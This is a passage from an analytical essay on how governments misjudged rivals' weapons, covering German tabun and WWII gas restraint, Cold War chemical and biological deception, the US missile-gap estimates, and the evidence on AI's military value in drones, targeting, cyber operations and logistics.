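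The law seems to have mattered less. Britain had accepted the Geneva Protocol, but in 1940 it prepared to use mustard gas on German troops if they landed on its beaches. In July 1944 Churchill asked for a "cold-blooded calculation" of whether using gas would benefit Britain. His military chiefs advised against it because it would probably not be decisive and Germany would retaliate. Legal and moral objections may have mattered more in the Pacific. By the summer of 1945 Japan had little ability to retaliate, and some American officers wanted to use gas, but the United States did not use it.

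These explanations reinforce each other. A government might have accepted retaliation if it had expected gas to bring a quick victory. Because generals expected fairly little from gas, even an uncertain threat of retaliation was enough to deter them.

### The tabun misjudgement

Germany had a gas that its enemies lacked, the first nerve agent, tabun. Gerhard Schrader, a chemist at IG Farben, discovered it in 1936 while looking for insecticides. Nerve agents stop muscles from relaxing, so the victim suffocates. According to HistoryNet's *Merciful Lie?*, Germany had 7,000 tons of shells and bombs filled with tabun by the end of the Second World War.

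On 15 May 1943, Hitler discussed the nerve agent tabun with Otto Ambros, IG Farben's chief expert on gas. Ambros described the meeting at his postwar trial, in testimony reproduced in the Mazal Library's *Nuernberg Military Tribunal, Volume VII*. He began by showing Hitler that Germany had produced less than half of what the General Staff had asked for of most gases. Hitler then asked what the other side was doing. Ambros replied that countries with plenty of ethylene, a raw material for mustard gas, could probably make more of it than Germany could. Hitler said that Germany had a monopoly on tabun. Ambros disagreed, saying that chemists had published on tabun as early as 1902 and that patents described sarin, a related agent. He added that other countries could soon copy these gases and make far more of them.

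The Allies had no nerve agents. Frank Dinan, an American chemist, searched the chemical literature from 1896 to 1912 and found no mention of tabun. He told HistoryNet that IG Farben's patent was secret and that Ambros, as a board member, must have known this. Dinan concludes that Ambros deliberately misled Hitler, but Ambros may have believed what he said. By one account, he also pointed out that Allied journals had published nothing on phosphorus insecticides since 1939, and took this as a sign of secret weapons research. A rival's silence is poor evidence of secret research, because a rival doing no research would also publish nothing. The Allies misread their evidence too. In 1943 a captured German chemist told British interrogators about a new kind of gas, and the British made little of it.

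Uncertainty about a rival's arsenal seems to have encouraged restraint, as it can in Baliga and Sjöström's model of secrecy, although the Allies were not trying to bluff.

It is less clear that the mistake changed the war. Ambros was a defendant with a strong motive to present himself as having prevented gas warfare, and he served a prison sentence for his part in slave labour. He also testified that Hitler did not seem to want to use gas, though some of the people around him did. In the Mazal Library transcript, Ambros names Goebbels, Bormann and Robert Ley as those in favour. He says that someone raised the idea again in August 1944, and that he and Albert Speer, the armaments minister, opposed it.

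Hitler would still have had good reasons to hold back if he had known that only Germany had tabun. The Allies could have answered with mustard gas and phosgene, and by 1944 they had far more bombers to drop them on German cities. They might also have outproduced Germany in tabun, although copying it could have taken a year or more, as copying mustard gas had. Knowing about the monopoly would have made a German gas attack more tempting, especially against the crowded Normandy beaches in June 1944, but we can only guess whether it would have been tempting enough.

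Germany kept producing tabun even though it suspected the Allies might have it too. At the 1943 meeting the army proposed making even more, and it withdrew the plan only some months later. Suspecting that a rival has a weapon can make a government afraid to use its own without stopping it from building more.

### False information in the Cold War

During the Cold War the United States deliberately misled the Soviet Union about its chemical and biological weapons, which may have encouraged the Soviet programmes it hoped to hinder. From 1959 Joseph Cassidy, an army sergeant, pretended to spy for Moscow in an operation called Shocker. He passed on real and fake nerve gas formulas to sidetrack Soviet research, according to a Publishers Weekly review of *Cassidy's Run*, the journalist David Wise's 2000 book about the operation.

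Wise's publisher, Penguin Random House, describes the operation as a ploy that "could have spurred" Moscow to create the world's most powerful nerve gas. The claim is cautious, and a Kirkus Reviews reviewer thought Wise worked hard to make the story more spectacular than it was. Soviet chemists had their own reasons to look for stronger agents, so any effect of Cassidy's formulas is hard to isolate.

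The biological case matters more because the Soviet programme became the largest in the world. *Polyakov's Run*, by the historian and former CIA analyst Raymond Garthoff (2000), describes a second channel to Moscow through Dmitri Polyakov, a Soviet military intelligence officer who secretly worked for the Americans. President Nixon ended the American offensive biological programme in November 1969, but Polyakov and others told Moscow that it had continued in secret.

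The Soviet leadership expanded its programme soon afterwards, but the dates only loosely support a link to the deception. The deception ended in mid-1971, according to slides from the University of Maryland (2013). The Virtual Biosecurity Center's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* says the Soviet Central Committee approved a massive expansion at the end of that year, while Garthoff dated the intensified work to January 1973. Garthoff also cited a secret Soviet decree of August 1967, which reviewed evidence of American chemical and biological work and called for a matching effort. He found the decree listed in an archive index but never obtained the text. The United States still had a real biological programme in 1967, so the decree could have been a response to accurate intelligence.

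The strongest evidence against the theory is that nobody has found a trace of the deception on the Soviet side. The University of Maryland slides note that the available Politburo documents never mention it and that no Soviet informant had heard of it. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* reports that Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, who spent a decade interviewing former Soviet scientists, still called it "a horrendous mistake". They thought it might have reinforced an existing belief that the Americans had never stopped. They also wrote that it "may have led to" the expansion of Soviet work on anthrax, according to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). Without Soviet evidence of the deception, the claim that it reinforced an existing belief is easier to defend.

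Soviet advocates could make their case without the double agents. According to Zilinskas, the programme had stagnated by the late 1960s, and some in the military wanted to close it because nuclear weapons seemed so much better. The biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov revived it by persuading Soviet leaders that genetic engineering would produce new weapons. He seems mainly to have wanted money for Soviet biology, which had fallen far behind the West. He is said, perhaps wrongly, to have remarked that the party would not fund ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the existing programme, wanted to keep it. Both men could argue that the Americans were secretly doing the same work, and Soviet military intelligence often exaggerated American capabilities anyway.

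True information also helped the Soviet programme. Some of its scientists told Leitenberg and Zilinskas that an article and a book by the American scientist Theodor Rosebury were the main reason their government strengthened the programme in the 1950s. Soviet engineers later based a small biological bomb closely on a declassified American design.

The expanded programme employed tens of thousands of people at its peak and broke the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons. It was probably also an overinvestment. The University of Maryland slides describe huge capacity for research and production but weak means of delivery, and no clear answer about whom the weapons were for. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 68 people.

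Andrian Danilevich, a senior Soviet military planner quoted by Zilinskas, said that chemical weapons had lost their significance once nuclear weapons existed. The Soviet Union still matched every American type because it "could not concede to the U.S. superiority in this field". American officials, partly misled by Soviet deception, thought the Soviet Union was ahead and would probably use gas in a serious war.

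## How did the United States come to believe in a missile gap?

With nuclear missiles, unlike with bombers and gas, the main unknown was how many the rival had. For about four years from 1957, American officials greatly overestimated how many intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) the Soviet Union had. They later learned the true number, so we can see what a government did once its uncertainty was gone.

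### Where the number 500 came from

The scare began with bombers. In July 1955 American attachés at an air display in Moscow counted 28 Bisons, new Soviet bombers that might be able to reach the United States. Air Force intelligence assumed that about twice as many existed, and by 1956 the official forecast was that the Soviet Union would have 500 long-range bombers within four or five years.

*Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) collection on the missile gap (Bird and Bird), reprints the journalist Fred Kaplan's account of how this forecast collapsed. The Air Force had assumed that the Soviet factory built Bison bombers in batches of ten. CIA economists studied tail numbers in photographs and found some ending in 10 to 14 and in 20 to 24, but none ending in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. The factory was building five at a time, so the Soviet Union had only about half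 as many bombers as the Air Force thought.

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an ICBM, and in October it used the same type of rocket to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. According to Kaplan, Air Force intelligence then essentially changed "bombers" to "ICBMs" in its estimates of Soviet forces and kept the number 500. American studies had suggested that the Soviet Union would need about 500 bombers to destroy its main targets in the United States, and analysts still believed it wanted that ability.

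The declassified texts confirm that American analysts chose the figure of 500 Soviet ICBMs without direct evidence that the Soviets were preparing for mass production. According to the CIA's *Soviet ICBM and Other Ballistic Missiles*, analysts moved their date for the first Soviet ICBMs forward from 1960–61 to 1958–59 after Sputnik. In the CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program* (December 1957), they expected ten prototypes at first, 100 missiles about a year later, and 500 two or at most three years after the first ten. They admitted that the figure of 500 was arbitrary. They then calculated that Soviet factories would have to build about 40 missiles a month at the peak, and that the force would cost the equivalent of $2.2 billion to $3.5 billion, depending on the launch sites. The Soviet economy could afford that, so they concluded that 500 missiles were feasible.

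That calculation could show only what the Soviet Union was able to build. The next estimate, from August 1958, predicted 100 missiles in 1960 and 500 in 1961 or 1962. The analysts warned in a footnote that these figures "do not represent an estimate of probable Soviet requirements or stockpiles" (reproduced in the State Department Office of the Historian's *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles*). Politicians compared the figures with American plans anyway. According to Kaplan, the United States expected to have 24 Atlas missiles ready in 1960 and 65 in 1961.

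President Eisenhower had already received a report from the Security Resources Panel (1957), a group of outside experts usually called the Gaither committee after its first chairman. In November 1957 the panel warned that the threat might become critical in 1959 or early 1960. It recommended increasing the planned initial force of American ICBMs from 80 to 600 and building fallout shelters across the country. A newspaper report kept by the CIA puts the cost of these proposals at $19 billion for weapons and $25 billion for civil defence over five years.

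The panel also wanted bombers to be able to take off at shorter notice and to use more airfields. Those measures would have been useful whether the Soviet Union had 50 missiles or 500, because they would have made a surprise attack less likely to succeed. The case for 520 extra American missiles depended much more on how many missiles the Soviets had.

### Too few tests

The best evidence against the gap was how seldom the Soviet Union tested its ICBM. By August 1958 the CIA had detected only six firings. Thomas Lanphier, an executive at Convair, the company that made the Atlas, told Senator Stuart Symington that the CIA was missing or hiding many more. When Allen Dulles, the CIA's director, stood by the figure of six, Lanphier objected that a missile needed at least twenty tests before it was ready for service, so a country about to deploy 100 must have fired more than six. His reasoning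 was sound, but with only six tests detected, it counted against the forecast of 100 missiles, which his company had an interest in defending.

A year later the total had reached 25, fewer than the 30 to 40 that a panel of American missile experts had expected. The experts concluded that the Soviet programme was proceeding at a "deliberate" pace, but still thought it could produce 400 to 500 missiles by late 1962.

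Official forecasts changed in the estimate of February 1960, which the Office of the Historian's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964* (1960) reproduces. For the first time the agencies counted missiles on launchers, because stored missiles would be of little use in the opening hours of a war, and tried to judge what the Soviet Union intended to build instead of what it could build. The new method was better, but in an election year it looked like a trick. Senator Lyndon Johnson summoned Dulles to explain why the government had changed it.

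The agencies could not agree on how many ICBM launchers the Soviet Union would have. The table gives their forecasts for mid-1961, when the true number was four.

| Date of estimate | CIA or majority | Air Force | Army and Navy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **February 1960** | 140–200 | 185 | about 140 |
| **August 1960** | 150 | 200 | 50 |
| **June 1961** | 50–100 | at least 120 | "a few" |
| **September 1961** | 10–25 | about 50 | with the majority |

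Kaplan attributes the Army and Navy's figure of 50 to the February 1960 estimate, but the declassified text for that month gives about 140. After that estimate, the agencies checked about 95 places where the Soviet Union might have put ICBMs and confirmed only one, the test range at Tyuratam in Kazakhstan. The Army and Navy then cut their forecast by almost two-thirds, to 50, while the Air Force raised its own slightly. The Air Force predicted 700 launchers for mid-1963, and the actual number was 91.

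US intelligence agencies had the same evidence but disagreed about how to interpret what they had not found. In August 1960 they could not identify a single operational Soviet ICBM launch site, or any troops training to use the missiles. The Army's intelligence chief argued that rejecting such negative evidence led to "unrealistic over-estimation". His Air Force counterpart expected Soviet leaders to seek military superiority, and thought the agencies should assume rapid growth until 1965 unless they had information to the contrary. Both opinions are in the Office of the Historian's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*.

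Each service's forecast also suited its budget. A large Soviet missile force would justify more missiles and bombers for the Air Force, while a small one would leave more money for the Army and Navy. The services that came closest to the truth may therefore have been partly lucky. According to Kaplan, the head of naval intelligence had earlier refused to believe that the Soviet Union had exploded an atomic bomb.

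A better estimate was possible at the time. British analysts worked from mostly the same raw intelligence and judged the Soviet ICBM programme more accurately than the Americans did, although they did poorly on shorter-range missiles. The CIA's own specialists noticed that signs of a large programme were missing. One of them, Roland Inlow, calculated that deploying 500 missiles on the predicted schedule might take as many as half a million construction workers, but nobody had seen such a workforce.

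Sherman Kent, who chaired the board that drafted the estimates, explained the difficulty in a February 1961 note included in the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970). American analysts knew a good deal about how the Soviet missile performed, because they could monitor its tests. Their evidence on production and deployment was so poor that Kent would have preferred to give no numbers at all. He felt he had to give them, because the ICBM was the one threat the United States could not answer. Because the weapon was so important, officials produced precise-looking figures that they would not have given for a less important one.

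### Khrushchev's bluff

The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the mistake. In February 1959 he announced that "we have organized the mass production of intercontinental ballistic missiles". CIA analysts studied his statements closely, and in June they accepted this one as fact.

The first Soviet ICBM, which Americans called the SS-6, was a good space rocket but a poor weapon. It was huge, it needed a lot of ground equipment, and its supercold fuel could not stay in the tanks for long. In memoirs excerpted in Time's *On Soviet Missile Development*, Khrushchev recalled worrying that an enemy could destroy the missile before launch. The Soviet Union deployed only four, at Plesetsk in the north. Khrushchev later admitted that they were "only a symbolic counterthreat", as quoted by the military history website Weapons and Warfare.

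Khrushchev's bluff worked because the Soviet Union was so secretive that Americans could not check it, and because belief in a large Soviet force was useful to the Air Force, to Convair and to Democrats running against a Republican administration. But the bluff also hurt Khrushchev, because the United States responded by building more missiles. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, a weak state can gain by leaving its arsenal in doubt, but the stronger state can choose only whether to attack, not whether to build more weapons.

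### U-2 and Corona

From 1956 the CIA's U-2 spy planes flew over the Soviet Union, too high at first for its air defences to reach. In 24 flights they photographed the main missile test centres but covered only a small part of the area where the Soviet Union might have deployed ICBMs. Eisenhower suspended the flights for sixteen months at the height of the missile gap controversy because of Soviet protests and hopes for arms control.

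Eisenhower doubted that there was a gap. He had asked an aide, Andrew Goodpaster, to find out what had become of the bomber gap, and learned that it had rested on many unsupported assumptions. But he kept the U-2 secret from Congress, so he could not explain his confidence to Symington and other Democrats who accused him of complacency. His doubts are evidence that a well-informed leader could have recognized the mistake at the time, though voters could not because he kept the intelligence secret.

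On 1 May 1960 the Soviet Union shot down the U-2 flown by Francis Gary Powers, who was on his way to photograph suspected ICBM sites, including Plesetsk. If he had completed the mission, the controversy over the missile gap might have ended before the presidential election that November.

Satellites took over from the U-2 within months. The CIA's Corona programme had its first full success in August 1960, on the fourteenth attempt, and that one mission brought back more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all the U-2 flights together. A single photograph could prove that a missile site existed, but analysts had to examine most of the likely areas before they could say that there were hardly any, so they could not settle the question at once. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet military intelligence officer who was spying for the CIA and the British, told them that the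 missile gap was a hoax. The June estimate still put the number of Soviet launchers at 50 to 100.

That summer's photographs revealed new sites under construction and showed that many suspected sites had no missiles. In September the agencies cut their estimate to 10 to 25 launchers, according to the Office of the Historian's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). They forecast 75 to 125 for mid-1963, and the true figure was 91. Only the Air Force dissented. By then the United States had about forty ICBMs, along with missile submarines and far more long-range bombers than the Soviet Union.

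The photographs also confirmed that the Soviet Union had about 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, most of them within range of Western Europe. American analysts had estimated that number correctly before they had good pictures. The Soviet Union had been arming fast, but mainly with missiles that could not cross an ocean.

The United States did not need Soviet consent to find this out, as it would have for inspections, so it learned that it was ahead in missiles while the Soviet Union was still trying to hide the fact.

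### A thousand Minutemen

The United States kept expanding its missile force after September 1961 and had deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles by 1967, which suggests that fear of the missile gap was not the only reason for the build-up. RealClearHistory's *Blame Bad Numbers for ICBM Scare* (2021) argues that the missile gap helped establish patterns in the nuclear arms race that lasted throughout the Cold War.

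Timing partly explains why the United States did not cut its missile programme when the gap proved imaginary. John F. Kennedy had promised during the 1960 campaign to close the gap. In February 1961 his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters that there was no gap, and the White House hurriedly disowned the remark. In March Kennedy asked Congress for money to double the capacity for producing Minuteman missiles. The intelligence agencies corrected their estimates several months later, but Kennedy could not easily cut the programme by then because he had campaigned on American weakness.

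When the government reconsidered its planned force, Carl Kaysen, a White House adviser, asked whether it was too large because officials had based it on an exaggerated estimate, and whether it might provoke a Soviet build-up. According to Weapons and Warfare, he had little effect, and a meeting that November set the number of ICBMs at 1,200. McNamara later settled on 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

The Minuteman was much harder to destroy than the Atlas because it sat in an underground silo and used solid fuel, which let crews launch it almost immediately. This was a good reason to replace the Atlas, but not to build 1,000 Minutemen, because a country needs fewer missiles if they would survive an attack. Alain Enthoven, a Pentagon analyst, found that extra warheads soon made little difference because the Soviet Union had relatively few large cities.

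Political bargaining explains the size of the American ICBM force better than any calculation of military need does. Desmond Ball reached this conclusion in *Politics and Force Levels* (1980), his study of the decision. Air Force leaders wanted several thousand ICBMs, and they had powerful allies in Congress. McNamara reportedly told Kennedy that Congress would murder him if he asked for fewer than 950. By the time of the decision, the programme was also hard to cut back because factories were at work and bases were under construction in several states.

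The corrected estimate probably had some effect. The Air Force wanted far more than 1,000 missiles, and McNamara would have found it harder to refuse several thousand if Americans had still believed in the gap. Bird and Bird credit the new estimate with letting the government plan its weapons programmes more rationally in 1962 and 1963.

It is harder to say how much of the Minuteman force was an overinvestment. In September 1961 the agencies still believed that Soviet leaders wanted several hundred ICBMs within a few years. Satellites could show only what the Soviet Union had already built, so several hundred American missiles were a reasonable precaution, but officials had much less evidence to justify the rest of the force.

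### Did the truth lead to the Cuban crisis?

The columnist Joseph Alsop published the American government's main finding within days. The government made the point officially on 21 October 1961, when Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy defence secretary, said in a speech that even after a Soviet surprise attack, the United States could strike back with at least as much force as the Soviet Union could use in striking first. The two countries were then in a dangerous dispute over Berlin, and the administration wanted Khrushchev to know that his threats no longer impressed it.

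About seven months later, Khrushchev decided to put nuclear missiles in Cuba. The timing suggests a connection. He had plenty of medium-range missiles, and from Cuba they could reach Washington and New York. He planned to put 40 launchers there, when the Soviet Union had 38 ICBM launchers at home. The plan would have roughly doubled the number of land-based missiles he could fire at the United States, far sooner than Soviet factories could have.

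Khrushchev had always known that Soviet forces were behind, so all he learned from Gilpatric's speech was that the Americans knew it too. That would have made his bluff useless and real missiles more urgent. He also had other motives for putting missiles in Cuba. He wanted to protect the island, which American-backed exiles had invaded in April 1961, and he resented the American Jupiter missiles in Turkey. Weapons and Warfare quotes his wish to teach Americans "just what it feels like to have enemy missiles pointing at you". We can say only that the disclosure probably strengthened his reasons for a gamble that he might have taken anyway.

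Silence would also have been risky, since Khrushchev could have kept using missiles he did not have to press his demands over Berlin. The speech was not what ended that pressure, however, because he had withdrawn his latest deadline four days earlier. If the disclosure did help to bring about the Cuban crisis, it was an unusual information hazard, because the United States was safer for knowing how weak its rival was but may have put itself at risk by announcing it.

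### Wohlstetter's objection

By the early 1970s many writers treated the missile gap as typical. They argued that American officials regularly exaggerated the Soviet threat and built too many weapons, which drove the Soviet Union to respond. Albert Wohlstetter, a nuclear strategist, attacked this view in two 1974 articles, *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* and *Rivals, but No Race*. He compared the forecasts that defence secretaries had given Congress since 1962 with what the Soviet Union later deployed. In most cases, Soviet deployments exceeded even the top of the predicted range. He added that American spending on nuclear forces had fallen since about 1960, which is hard to reconcile with a constantly escalating arms race.

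Wohlstetter had himself contributed to the earlier alarm. In a January 1959 article, *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, he warned that a surprise attack might destroy American bombers on the ground. He argued that what mattered was how many American weapons would survive, not how many missiles each side had. Kaplan writes, however, that Wohlstetter and his colleagues at the RAND Corporation received only the higher Air Force estimates. They tested their conclusions by assuming an attack with 150 or 250 Soviet missiles and believed they were being cautious.

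His figures for the 1960s have proved largely accurate. The CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development* also concludes that American forecasters underestimated how much Soviet leaders would sacrifice to match or exceed American missile deployments. By October 1972 the Soviet Union had 1,527 ICBM launchers, according to The Black Vault's *Soviet Forces for Intercontinental Attack* (1972), nearly seventeen times as many as in mid-1963.

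Critics, including Michael Nacht in *The Delicate Balance of Error* (1975), questioned Wohlstetter's choice of evidence. His comparison began in 1962, just after the largest overestimate of the period. It also compared numbers of missiles and bombers, although by then the superpowers were competing in quality too. Americans developed missiles with several warheads partly because they feared a nationwide Soviet missile defence, but the Soviet Union deployed only 64 interceptors, around Moscow.

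Wohlstetter's evidence refutes the claim that American officials always exaggerated, but it does not rule out an arms race. If the Soviet Union expanded its force to catch up with 1,000 Minutemen, as Kaysen had feared, American forecasters would have guessed too low because they underestimated its reaction to the American build-up. The CIA's description of Soviet leaders trying to match American deployments fits this reading. But the Soviet Union might have built the missiles even if the United States had stopped at a few hundred. The person interviewed in a HistoryNet article on Khrushchev argues that Soviet leaders learned from his failures that it was dangerous not to have at least some strategic parity. They could have learned this from the Cuban missile crisis alone, because the United States already had a large advantage then, long before it finished its Minuteman force.

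## How much is known about what AI does for military power?

The best evidence on military AI concerns one of its most modest uses, steering a small drone through the last part of its flight. Evidence is weaker for larger claims, and the claim that superintelligence would bring global dominance rests on argument alone. Better spying would help less than it did with the missile gap. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that assessments of its abilities are often wrong.

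### Drones that finish the attack themselves

Most attack drones in Ukraine are small quadcopters flown by a pilot wearing video goggles. The radio link often fails near the ground or when the enemy jams it. With AI guidance, the pilot picks a target on the screen and software locks onto its image, so the drone keeps steering towards it even if the link drops. CEPA, a Washington think tank, describes a Ukrainian unit attacking vehicles this way from about 20 kilometres away. One Ukrainian company sells the guidance module for $300, according to the Carnegie Endowment study *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026).

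The most quoted figure comes from CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which reports that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that successfully engage their target from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent, so a unit needs one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. But the study draws on interviews with Ukrainian officials and with manufacturers, who have a product to sell. Its measure of success is also loose, because Ukrainian forces expect these drones to strike within a "reasonable radius", not at an exact point.

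Jajcay (2025), in *I Fought in Ukraine and Here’s Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck*, logged the results of his drone team's flights over six months in 2024 and 2025. The drones had no navigation aids, yet 43 per cent of flights hit the intended target and exploded. Enemy jamming brought down 31 per cent, and Ukrainian jamming and radio interference brought down about 6 per cent more. If AI guidance had turned all of those losses into hits, the team's hit rate would have been about 80 per cent. The CSIS figure for guided drones is therefore believable, at least as an upper limit, but its figure for unguided ones looks low for this team.

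The estimated value of the guidance depends largely on the success rate of drones without it. Jajcay puts the cost of a flight at about $500, so a guided one would cost about $800. At a 75 per cent success rate, each hit then costs about $1,070. Without guidance, a hit costs about $3,300 if 15 per cent of drones succeed but only $1,160 if 43 per cent do. The module therefore cuts the cost of a hit by two-thirds in the first case and by 8 per cent in the second. British planners made a similar choice of baseline in 1924, when they tripled their forecasts by using London's casualty rate instead of the national one. To measure the effect of the guidance, Ukraine would need to send the same crews against similar targets, under similar jamming, with the guidance switched on for half the flights.

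A drone can also hit its target without changing the battle. Most of Jajcay's flights attacked targets that a mortar or another drone had already hit. On fewer than one flight in ten, his team did something that only this kind of drone could do, and he advised NATO armies to buy mortars instead.

That advice may already be out of date. Axe (2026) writes in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* that Jajcay was right at the time, but that AI guidance has since largely solved the jamming problem. Ukraine began using it widely on short-range drones in 2025, and in spring 2026 on larger drones that attack supply convoys up to about 150 miles behind the front. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, agrees that Russian jamming has not kept up with the drones. Destroying convoys matters more than hitting a damaged truck again, so the newer drones may have much more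 military value, although neither source gives a success rate for them.

National totals for drone strikes do not show how much AI contributed. Ukraine recorded 819,737 video-confirmed drone strikes in 2025, nearly a third of them on soldiers (DroneXL, 2026). Drones accounted for 80 per cent of the targets Ukraine destroyed that year (Osborne, *Ukraine Uses 80% Drones For Russian Target Strikes*). By September 2026 a former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, put their share of battlefield strikes at 95 per cent (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). People steered most of these drones for most of the flight. In 2024 Ukraine built nearly two million drones of all kinds and began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced ones.

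A rough calculation suggests that the minority of drones with guidance did not greatly raise the average success rate in 2025. Steckler says that Ukraine uses about 9,000 drones a day, which would be 3.3 million over a year. The number of recorded strikes is a quarter of that. Some of the drones were only scouting, so the success rate among those sent to attack was higher, but it was probably well short of 70 per cent.

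Success rates also fall when the enemy adapts. Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses* reports Ukrainian data on GMLRS, an American guided rocket. Nearly 70 per cent hit their targets in 2022, about 30 per cent in 2023 and 2024, and often only about 8 per cent in 2025. The rocket does not use AI guidance, but the Russians have as much reason to counter the new drones. They already use decoys, smoke and cloaks that hide body heat.

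Armies also get better for other reasons. In RUSI's *How AI drones are changing the war in Ukraine*, an expert at the British defence think tank attributes part of Ukraine's recent improvement to better use of drones, but more of it to the way Ukraine now combines drones with infantry and artillery.

### Finding targets faster

AI can also help an army decide what to strike. Software searches satellite and drone images for vehicles or missile launchers and puts the candidates on a shared map, where officers assign a weapon to each one they approve. An army that does this quickly can hit a mobile launcher before it drives away.

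The main American system is Maven, made by the software company Palantir. Steckler cites an intelligence official who said that Americans once processed fewer than 100 targets a day, that image recognition raised this to 1,000, and that adding Anthropic's language model Claude raised it to 5,000. But in the first 38 days of the war with Iran, American forces struck about 340 targets a day. If Maven could process 5,000, finding targets no longer limited the campaign, and finding them faster would have added little.

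Exercises give some idea of the labour saved. *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), by Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), reports that about 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven in exercises, matched the output of a targeting staff of more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The saving is so large that some of it must be real, but the comparison is between an exercise and a war. Ordinary software and communications also improved a great deal in the two decades between them.

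The US Air Force made a fairer comparison in 2025, covering quality as well as speed, when it gave software and human teams the same planning problems in a series of experiments called DASH. In one, the software proposed ten courses of action in about eight seconds, while people took 16 minutes to propose three, but some of the software's plans would not have worked. In a later round the Air Force judged 97 per cent of the best program's plans to be viable, against 48 per cent of the human ones. However, the Air Force was assessing its own experiment, and nobody carried out the plans against a real enemy.

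Identifying targets faster can do harm if the identifications are inaccurate. Katrina Manson reported for Bloomberg in 2024 that soldiers in the 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time, while Maven did so about 60 per cent of the time, and less than 30 per cent in snow. Newer software may do much better, but even if 2 per cent of proposed targets are wrong, a staff that processes 100 a day has to catch two mistakes, and one that processes 5,000 has to catch 100.

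### Cyber operations

An AI model that finds flaws in software could let a state spy on its enemy's plans or shut down its radar and supply systems at the start of a war. Defenders can use the same model to find and repair the flaws first. The advantage therefore goes to whichever side acts faster, and armed forces are often slow to update old systems.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests how well AI models can attack simulated networks. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that in May 2026 a new version of Anthropic's Mythos broke through one of these networks in six out of ten attempts. It also broke through a second network, which no model had done before, in three out of ten. These tests show that a model can carry out a long attack from beginning to end, but they don't measure what such an attack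 would be worth in a war.

American intelligence agencies have tried Mythos on real systems. Finley (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, quotes an unnamed official who said the model found flaws within hours, but that this did not mean it could have exploited them in that time. Senator Mark Warner had made a much stronger claim at a hearing that June, saying the tool "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours. He attributed this to the general in charge of the National Security Agency, which declined to comment. Without a published account of the test, outsiders cannot tell whether Mythos broke into the systems or only found flaws in them.

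It is also unclear how much Mythos adds to what other models can do. The Associated Press story quotes a letter in which more than 100 security experts and executives called the Mythos models "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". The signatories wanted the government to lift restrictions on the models, so they had a reason to play down the danger. But if they are right, a rival could get much the same ability elsewhere, and Mythos would give its owner only a small military advantage.

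An hour before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Russian hackers disabled tens of thousands of modems that used the Viasat satellite network, including some that the Ukrainian military relied on, but Ukrainian forces used other means of communication and kept fighting. As with the first use of gas at Ypres, the victim of a cyberattack starts fixing the weakness once it notices the attack. A state that has found a serious flaw in a rival's systems therefore has to keep it secret, which makes the flaw hard to use as a deterrent. Rendall and colleagues warn that, because of this secrecy, a government might enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already broken into its systems, and both sides might expect to win.

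### Logistics and staff work

Armed forces spend much of their effort on moving supplies, repairing equipment and writing reports, and AI may save more labour there than at the front. CSET's *Honchoing AI in the Air Force* argues that visions of drone swarms distract from this more practical work. According to CSIS, AI already replaces 99 per cent of the human labour in some of Ukraine's analysis of audio and text intelligence.

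The military value of such savings is hard to measure, because it is unclear how much better spare-parts forecasts help an army win battles. Officials at the Pentagon's research agency reportedly said that DART, a planning program that helped move American forces to the Gulf in 1990–91, repaid thirty years of government spending on AI. But the agency had spent that money itself, so it had an interest in showing that the spending was worthwhile.

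In 2022, however, the US Government Accountability Office found that the armed services had made limited progress in predicting equipment breakdowns, twenty years after the Pentagon had told them to start. Poor records are one obstacle to using AI for this work. In 2024 the manager of an Army AI project, quoted by Steckler, said the Army's data was in "pretty tough shape", scattered and unlabelled.

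### From a capable model to a capable force

Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, sorts the obstacles to military AI into eight kinds: technical, cultural, bureaucratic, political and industrial problems, testing, integration into units, and human oversight. Small drones face several of these obstacles. The best object-recognition models that fit on a drone's small computer perform about 30 per cent worse than their laboratory versions. An American manufacturer told CNN that building a drone in the United States can cost a hundred times as much, because American rules exclude Chinese parts from weapons. After a drone is delivered, soldiers still have to learn to use and trust it. During fighting with the Houthis of Yemen in 2024, an American warship's captain delayed installing an AI update because he was unsure about relying on it in combat.

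Steckler's best example comes from his own service. From 2014 the US Army paired Apache helicopters with Shadow drones. The Shadow was slow to launch and could not fly in weather that the Apache could handle, so some units left it behind when they went to war. The Army kept the scheme until 2025, and was still publishing papers in favour of it months after announcing that it would end. In 2021 it named Steckler's squadron its best aviation battalion, partly for its commitment to the pairing. Officers won praise for persisting with the scheme and had few ways to report that it was failing. If an army treats its AI systems the same way, its own reports will be poor evidence of their value.

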